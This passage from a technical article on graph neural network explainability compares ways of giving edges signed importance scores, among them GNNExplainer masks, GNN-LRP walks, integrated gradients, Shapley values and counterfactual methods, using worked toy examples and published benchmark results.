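7. Compare the ranking with random rankings and with an untrained mask. *Measuring What Matters* recommends at least 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment. Report Fidelity− with its sign, and if it is clearly negative, look for evidence against the prediction among the omitted edges.

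## Scores that keep the sign, and what they cost

To recover the negative contributions, an analyst can repair the mask or use a method without one. The simplest repair changes only the class that GNNExplainer explains.

### A second mask for the opposite class

In a two-class network, a mask trained for the opposite class keeps the negative edges and deletes the positive ones. Subtracting this mask from the original gives each edge a score between −1 and 1. When He, Mishne and their co-authors tried this on the two-colour benchmark, the scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the edge gradients.

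On the five-edge node, the best masks are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the predicted class and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 for the opposite class, if a small size penalty removes the irrelevant edge from both. The difference is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. Every sign is correct, but the +2 and +0.5 edges have the same score, so the similarity to the true contributions is only

4 / (2 × √5.5) = 0.853

The benchmark could hardly reveal this loss. All red nodes have the same features, so in a one-layer network every red edge contributes the same amount. The same is true of blue edges. The task treats the two colours symmetrically, so the trained weights are probably close to equal and opposite, which would give scores of 1 and −1 nearly the right proportions. For a node with one red and one blue neighbour, the similarity would still be 0.974 even if one edge contributed 1.6 times as much as the other.

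The size penalty can also affect the two masks differently. With α = 0.1, the first mask keeps only the +2 edge, as before. The negative edges produce less confidence in the opposite class, so the second mask keeps the −1 edge in full and the −0.5 edge at 0.77. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives 1, 0, 0, −0.77 and −1. The +0.5 edge now looks irrelevant, while the −0.5 edge gets a strong score.

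Subtraction also helps when the masks are only partly trained. After two default runs with Adam, the five-edge node's four relevant edges would score roughly +0.45 or −0.45. An irrelevant edge that the size penalty lowers in both masks would score about 0, although its raw logit would be negative.

Both runs should start from the same random values. Otherwise an irrelevant edge can start above the tipping point in one run and below it in the other. In the 40-edge molecule, such an edge could end at 0.83 in one mask and 0.23 in the other, and so score 0.60 or −0.60.

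### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a class has no single opposite. Suppose a network gives red a score of 2, blue a score of 1 and green a score of 0, and one edge supplies the whole blue score. Red's softmax probability is 0.665. Deleting the edge leaves red's score at 2 but raises its probability to 0.787. The edge therefore counts against red if the analyst wants to explain red's probability, but not if the analyst wants to explain its score.

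Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, use three such quantities: the class's score, its probability and its margin over the other classes. The margin is

margin = z_c − log Σ e^(z_k), summed over all classes k other than c

This equals the log-odds of class c. The blue edge adds nothing to red's score but lowers red's margin by 0.62. A signed method can explain the margin as easily as the score.

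Fixing this with masks is more awkward. Training one mask for each rival class multiplies the computation and gives each edge several scores. Training a single mask to lower the explained class's probability avoids both problems, but the size penalty may then keep only the edges that support the strongest rival. The three-colour experiment by He, Mishne and their co-authors leaves this question open, because they report the subtraction only for two colours.

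### Masks that can go below zero

Another repair removes the sigmoid and lets each weight take any value. In the linear one-layer network, a step of plain gradient descent without penalties changes an edge's weight by

change in ω = η (1 − p) c

The factor η(1 − p) is the same for every edge, so the changes keep the signs of the contributions and stay proportional to them however long training lasts. If every weight starts at 1, then 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 change the five weights by about +0.36, +0.09, 0, −0.09 and −0.18. But the first step already has these proportions, because it is the edge gradient multiplied by a constant, so further training adds nothing to the explanation in this network.

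Adam does not preserve the proportions, because its step size does not depend on the overall scale of an edge's gradient. The four edges that matter all move the same distance, two up and two down.

The weights also don't converge. With plain gradient descent, the +2 edge's weight rises by 1.9 in 10,000 steps and by 3.6 in a million steps. The ratios between the edges' weights stay correct, but the size of the weights depends on the number of steps.

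GNNExplainer's usual penalties do not solve this. The size penalty in PyTorch Geometric adds up the mask values, so negative weights would reduce it. The entropy penalty is defined only for values from 0 to 1. Penalising absolute values would stop negative weights from reducing the size penalty, but it favours putting all the weight on the largest contributor. With α = 0.005, the best mask would be about 3 on the +2 edge and 0 everywhere else.

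A quadratic penalty, (λ/2) Σ (ω − 1)², works better here. At the best mask,

ω − 1 = (1 − p) c / λ

so the changes are finite and proportional to the contributions, even if Adam is the optimiser that finds them. With λ = 1, the weights are 1.29, 1.07, 1, 0.93 and 0.86.

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) keeps each weight between −1 and 1. It preserves signs in the linear one-layer network, where the best mask is (1, 1, any value, −1, −1). However, it saturates at both ends. Because tanh(m) = 2σ(2m) − 1, a tanh logit of 2.5 is as saturated as a sigmoid logit of 5.

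In deeper networks, even the signs can be wrong. In the earlier two-layer example, messages pass from u to w and from w to v, and the score is 3ω₁ω₂ − ω₂. The full graph scores 2. Deleting u→w lowers the score to −1 and deleting w→v lowers it to 0, so both edges support the prediction. But the highest-scoring tanh mask gives both edges a weight of −1, which raises the score to 4. u's message crosses both edges, so its sign flips twice and it still supports the prediction. w's own message, which opposed the prediction, crosses only w→v, so its sign flips once and it becomes support. Training that starts with both weights at zero moves towards this mask, and a user would then read both supporting edges as evidence against the class.

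A negative weight also sends the GNN messages unlike any it received in training, because a node's features cannot be negative after a ReLU, but a reversed message contains negative numbers. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes several architectures, including FAGCN, GGCN and GloGNN, that use negative weights themselves, for graphs whose neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes. These networks do receive reversed messages in training, although a negative weight inside the network does not necessarily mean a negative contribution to the prediction.

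No published work seems to have tested either kind of mask as a signed explanation of a frozen GNN. The closest papers address other questions. *Ensemble manifold based regularized multi-modal graph convolutional network for cognitive ability prediction* (2021) uses an edge mask with no upper limit, but a ReLU keeps it from going below 0, and the network is retrained with the mask. *Interpretable A-posteriori Error Indication for Graph Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2023) compares tanh with ReLU in a layer that selects parts of a graph. Both versions highlighted similar structures, and tanh had the lower loss. That layer is also part of the trained network, and its masks mark selected regions rather than evidence for and against a class.

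### Gradients, occlusion and walks

The remaining signed methods need no mask training. The two simplest, the edge gradient and occlusion, give the exact contributions on the five-edge node but can miss redundant edges.

Both also give each edge a single number, which can hide opposing effects. In the two-layer example, they give w→v a score of +2, although that edge carries both u's message, worth +3, and w's own message, worth −1.

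*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) separates the two with GNN-LRP, a method that scores walks instead of edges. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each layer, that a message can follow from the input to the output. In the gradient version of the method, the relevance of a walk is

R = ( ∂x_L/∂x_(L−1) · … · ∂x₁/∂x₀ ) · x₀

where x₀ holds the features of the first node and the later terms are the representations of the nodes that follow. GNN-LRP replaces these derivatives with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

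The scores depend on the choice of rule. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) gives a common one, LRP-γ, which replaces the weights W with W + γ · max(0, W). With γ = 0, the scores for the five-edge node equal the exact contributions. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weights, and the scores become 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. They still add up to 1.0, but the irrelevant edge now appears to support the prediction and the negative edges look weaker.

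The main drawback is the number of walks. A graph of 100 nodes with ten neighbours each has 10 million walks in a five-layer network. Two conference papers from 2022 and 2023, both posted again in 2026, avoid listing every walk. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* adds up the relevance of all walks inside a chosen subgraph, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* finds the most relevant walks in polynomial instead of exponential time.

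He, Mishne and their co-authors propose a simpler search. On Infection task nodes with only one shortest path from an infected node, it recovered 99.07 per cent of those paths, compared with 91.12 per cent for a version of the earlier search. Both took about eight seconds. They describe their search as exact, but this looks doubtful because it keeps only one partial walk per node and could discard one that belongs to the best complete walk.

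*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) criticizes GNN-LRP for multiplying gradients by inputs, because methods of this kind may respond too little to the network's own weights. FlowX estimates a walk's importance by removing parts of the network. A single walk can't be removed on its own, so the method deletes one edge in one layer at a time, in random order, and divides the change in output equally among the walks that the deletion cuts off. It repeats this 50 times, which takes 6,000 runs for 40 directed edges and three layers.

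Dividing a score change equally among walks can hide the sign of each walk's contribution. If w→v is deleted first in the two-layer example, the score falls by 2 and both walks get +1, although one contributed +3 and the other −1. Changing the order of deletions only partly corrects this.

### Dividing a walk among its edges

Users often want one score per edge, which means dividing each walk's relevance among its edges. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, do this directly. They write the network's output as a sum of products, each of which contains edges, features and fixed weights. Removing any factor makes its product zero, so they divide the product equally among its variables. In their illustration, the output is

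10·A₁₁·A₁₂·A₂₃ + 8·A₁₁·A₁₃·A₃₃ + 11·A₁₂·A₂₁·A₁₃

where each A is 1 if that edge exists. Edge A₁₁ gets 10/3 from the first product and 8/3 from the second, or 6 in total.

On the five-edge node, every product contains one edge and one feature, so the edges receive half of each contribution: +1, +0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.5. The features receive the other half. The edge scores keep their signs and their relative sizes.

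Integrated gradients reach a similar division by calculus. The method raises all edge weights together from 0 to 1 and averages each edge's gradient along the way:

IG(e) = ∫₀¹ (∂z/∂ωₑ) dt, with every weight equal to t

The scores add up to the difference between the full graph's score and the score of a graph with every message blocked. Di Mauro and colleagues call this the completeness identity.

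Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are edges, and an edge's value is the average change in score when it joins a set S of the other edges:

φ(e) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ z(S with e) − z(S) ]

An exact calculation needs the score for all 2ⁿ sets, about 10¹² for 40 edges, so in practice software samples some and estimates the rest.

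Both methods give the exact contributions on the five-edge node. The table compares all five methods on the two-layer example, where the full graph scores 2. Its GOAt scores leave out the features, so each product is shared only among edges.

| Method | Edge u→w | Edge w→v | Sum | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | +3 | +2 | +5 | One backward pass |
| Occlusion | +3 | +2 | +5 | One run per edge |
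| Integrated gradients | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 | One backward pass per step along the path |
| Shapley values | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 | Up to 2ⁿ runs, or sampling |
| GOAt | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 | A new derivation for each architecture |

The last three agree because each splits the +3 equally between the two edges that u's message crosses. They can differ when a walk crosses the same edge twice. If a product contains ω₁²ω₂, Shapley values give each edge half, while integrated gradients give the first edge two thirds. Lu and colleagues' definition counts each variable once, like Shapley values, but their working formula counts every occurrence.

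Integrated gradients and Shapley values also handle redundancy better than occlusion does. If the score in the toy epidemic is the smaller of 1 and ω₁ + ω₂, occlusion gives both edges 0, while the other two methods give each edge one half.

All three have weaknesses in nonlinear networks. Integrated gradients use graphs with fractional messages, so introduced evidence can affect them as it does a mask. Shapley values use whole edges, but many of the sampled sets contain so few edges that the graph looks unlike anything in the training data.

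GOAt's difficulty comes from the ReLU, whose on/off state it treats as another variable in the product. Lu and colleagues divide that variable's share equally among all the inputs that could affect it, and acknowledge that this is an approximation. The approximation can reverse the sign of an edge's contribution. Suppose the score is max(0, 2ω₁ − 0.2ω₂), which is 1.8 when both edges are present. Leaving the features out again, the second edge gets −0.1 from its own product and +0.45 from the ReLU's share, for a total of +0.35, even though deleting that edge would raise the score by 0.2.

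### Signed scores on tasks with known answers

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared four explainers on artificial gene networks in which they had planted a signal. The signal was in a single node in one test, and in the others it covered a hub and its neighbours, a connected pathway, or a cascade that grew stronger from node to node. The table shows the share of total absolute score that each method gave to the correct nodes.

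| Signal | GNNExplainer | Saliency | LRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Pathway | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

LRP and integrated gradients did best when several nodes carried the signal. When only one node did, saliency ranked the correct node first every time and GNNExplainer did so 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for LRP and integrated gradients.

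The measure puts GNNExplainer at a disadvantage. A barely trained mask scores every node at about one half, so much of its total score falls on the wrong nodes even if the ranking is correct. On the pathway task, GNNExplainer's highest-scoring node was always correct. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it measures how well the methods locate a signal but not whether their signs are right.

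The results on real data are mixed too. The team trained a network on gene activity in 1,222 breast cancer samples and compared the scores around four known cancer genes with the background level. Integrated gradients scores were 4.4 to 11.2 times the background level in these neighbourhoods, while GNNExplainer scores were below 0.3 times. But for ranking all genes, integrated gradients had an AUC of about 0.3, which is worse than chance. Saliency had the best AUC, at about 0.6.

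### Pruning a graph with Shapley values

Akkas and Azad (2025) tested the sign more directly in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*. They wanted to delete as many edges as possible from large graphs without making the network less accurate. They used GNNShap, which estimates Shapley values by running the network on sampled sets of edges and fitting a linear model to the results. They averaged each edge's scores over all the nodes whose predictions it could affect, and deleted the edges with the lowest averages first.

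On Cora, deleting 80 per cent of the edges lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent and cut the arithmetic for message passing by 64 per cent. On PubMed, a graph attention network kept its full accuracy after the same amount of pruning. GNNShap generally did better than the other explainers, including GNNExplainer, although all performed similarly for a graph convolutional network on CiteSeer.

They then repeated the pruning with the absolute values of the same scores. Accuracy fell significantly, because edges with large negative scores now ranked as important and stayed in the graph. In one example from Cora, the edge with the strongest effect on a node had a negative score, and deleting it improved the result. The two pruning runs differ only in whether the scores keep their sign, so the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the sign carries useful information.

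Keeping the sign does not explain all of GNNShap's advantage. Integrated gradients can also produce negative scores, but it did not clearly outperform the unsigned methods in these tests. Averaging also has a drawback, because an edge that helps one node and harms another can end up with a score near zero.

The experiment also favours pruning by explanation because the scores explain the classes that the network predicted from the full graph. The edges that survive are those that support these predictions, so a pruned graph should reproduce most of them, including the mistakes. Akkas and Azad note that the scores can be misleading if the original network is inaccurate. The savings come only after many runs on the full graph, so they matter most if the same graph will be used for a long time.

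### What it means to remove an edge

A signed score still depends on what "without the edge" means. At the averaging node, the irrelevant edge scores −0.05 if the analyst deletes it and 0 if the analyst only blocks its message. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions give the same output if the network sums its messages and no message's coefficient depends on which other edges exist. Graph isomorphism networks meet these conditions, but graph convolutional and attention networks do not.

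They tested the difference on nine graph classification datasets, with networks of two to five layers. They computed integrated gradients in two ways, one for deleting edges and one for blocking messages, and tested both resulting rankings with both kinds of removal. For graph isomorphism networks, the results agreed to within 0.00001. For the other architectures, the comparison between the two rankings depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 cases. In nine of these, each ranking did better under the kind of removal it was computed for.

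An explainer can therefore get a higher published fidelity score simply because it removes edges in the same way as the test. PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer blocks messages, so a test that deletes edges measures the effect of a slightly different change.

An undirected edge can also have two scores, one for each direction, which can be combined or reported separately. Di Mauro and colleagues add the two integrated gradients, which preserves the total. This is sounder than averaging two mask values, but scores of +2 and −2 still add up to 0, the score of an irrelevant edge. Reporting both scores avoids this problem.

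### Why counterfactual masks do not help

Counterfactual explainers look for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. They are poorly suited to finding negative evidence, because deleting a negative edge strengthens the prediction. On the five-edge node, the +2 edge is the only one whose deletion changes the class, so the counterfactual explanation contains only that edge.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) combines this approach with the usual one. Its method, CF², requires that the explanation alone give the original prediction and that removing it change the prediction. It also penalizes every edge in the explanation. Adding the −1 edge to an explanation that contains the +2 edge would make all three terms worse. The explanation's score would fall from 2 to 1, the score of the rest of the graph would rise from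 −1 to 0, and the explanation would have one more edge.

*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also optimises for both necessity and sufficiency, with mask values between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues' formulas allow any real number in the mask, but their method keeps only edges with values above 0.5, so it would discard any edge with a negative value.

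These methods improve on GNNExplainer in other ways. For each method, the table shows the percentage of cases where the explanation alone keeps the prediction and the percentage where removing the explanation changes it.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | CF-GNNExplainer (counterfactual only) | CF² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 45.6 / 72.2 | 41.1 / 75.3 | 68.2 / 76.7 |
| Tree-Cycles | 59.7 / 100 | 31.9 / 100 | 81.9 / 100 |
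| Mutag, selected molecules | 97.4 / 71.8 | 7.5 / 96.3 | 100 / 97.4 |
| NCI1 | 62.2 / 92.1 | 31.4 / 97.1 | 63.8 / 100 |
| CiteSeer | 90.1 / 66.7 | 82.0 / 69.5 | 94.5 / 71.0 |

On the selected Mutag molecules, the purely counterfactual method usually found edges that were necessary for the prediction, but those edges were sufficient only 7.5 per cent of the time. Removing a few bonds can break a toxic group even though those bonds alone don't make up the group.

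Counterfactual masks can reveal evidence against the true class when the network's prediction is wrong. They find the edges that support the wrong prediction, which in a two-class network are the edges that count against the correct class. This works for the same reason as the reversed mask, but it does not help when the prediction is correct.

### The case for a small sufficient subgraph

Bounded masks can reasonably be defended because GNNExplainer was meant to find a small part of the graph that is enough for the prediction, while a list of signed contributions serves a different purpose. For the five-edge node, the +2 edge alone gives a probability of 0.881. Someone who wants to know which single connection could justify the prediction needs only that edge, and the negative edges don't belong in the answer.

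Signed scores may not show which part of the graph is enough to preserve the prediction. In the toy epidemic, Shapley values give each sick neighbour one half, but they do not show that either neighbour alone would be enough. A sufficient subgraph needs only one of them. On the pathway task, GNNExplainer reliably found some of the correct nodes and spread the rest of its score widely. Higgins and colleagues think this suggests that it is better at finding a subset that preserves the prediction than at recovering the whole pathway.

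Some benchmarks may penalise a good sufficient explanation. In the synthetic graphs with "house" shapes, the ground-truth explanation is the whole house. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that a triangle or a square from the house also gave the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy. Yet an explainer that returns only the triangle scores lower because it omits the other edges.

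The defence gives better reason to look for a sufficient subgraph than to trust the one GNNExplainer returns. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GNNExplainer's subgraph kept the original prediction in at least 90 per cent of cases on two datasets, but in only 46 to 62 per cent on the other three. Users therefore need to run the network on each extracted subgraph before they call it sufficient.

Readers need to read a sigmoid-bounded mask as a selection, in which a value near 0 means only that the subgraph does not need the edge. If the network predicts that a molecule is toxic, a sufficient subgraph might consist of the nitro group alone. A chemist who wants to know whether a carboxyl group lowers the predicted toxicity would need a signed score for that group.
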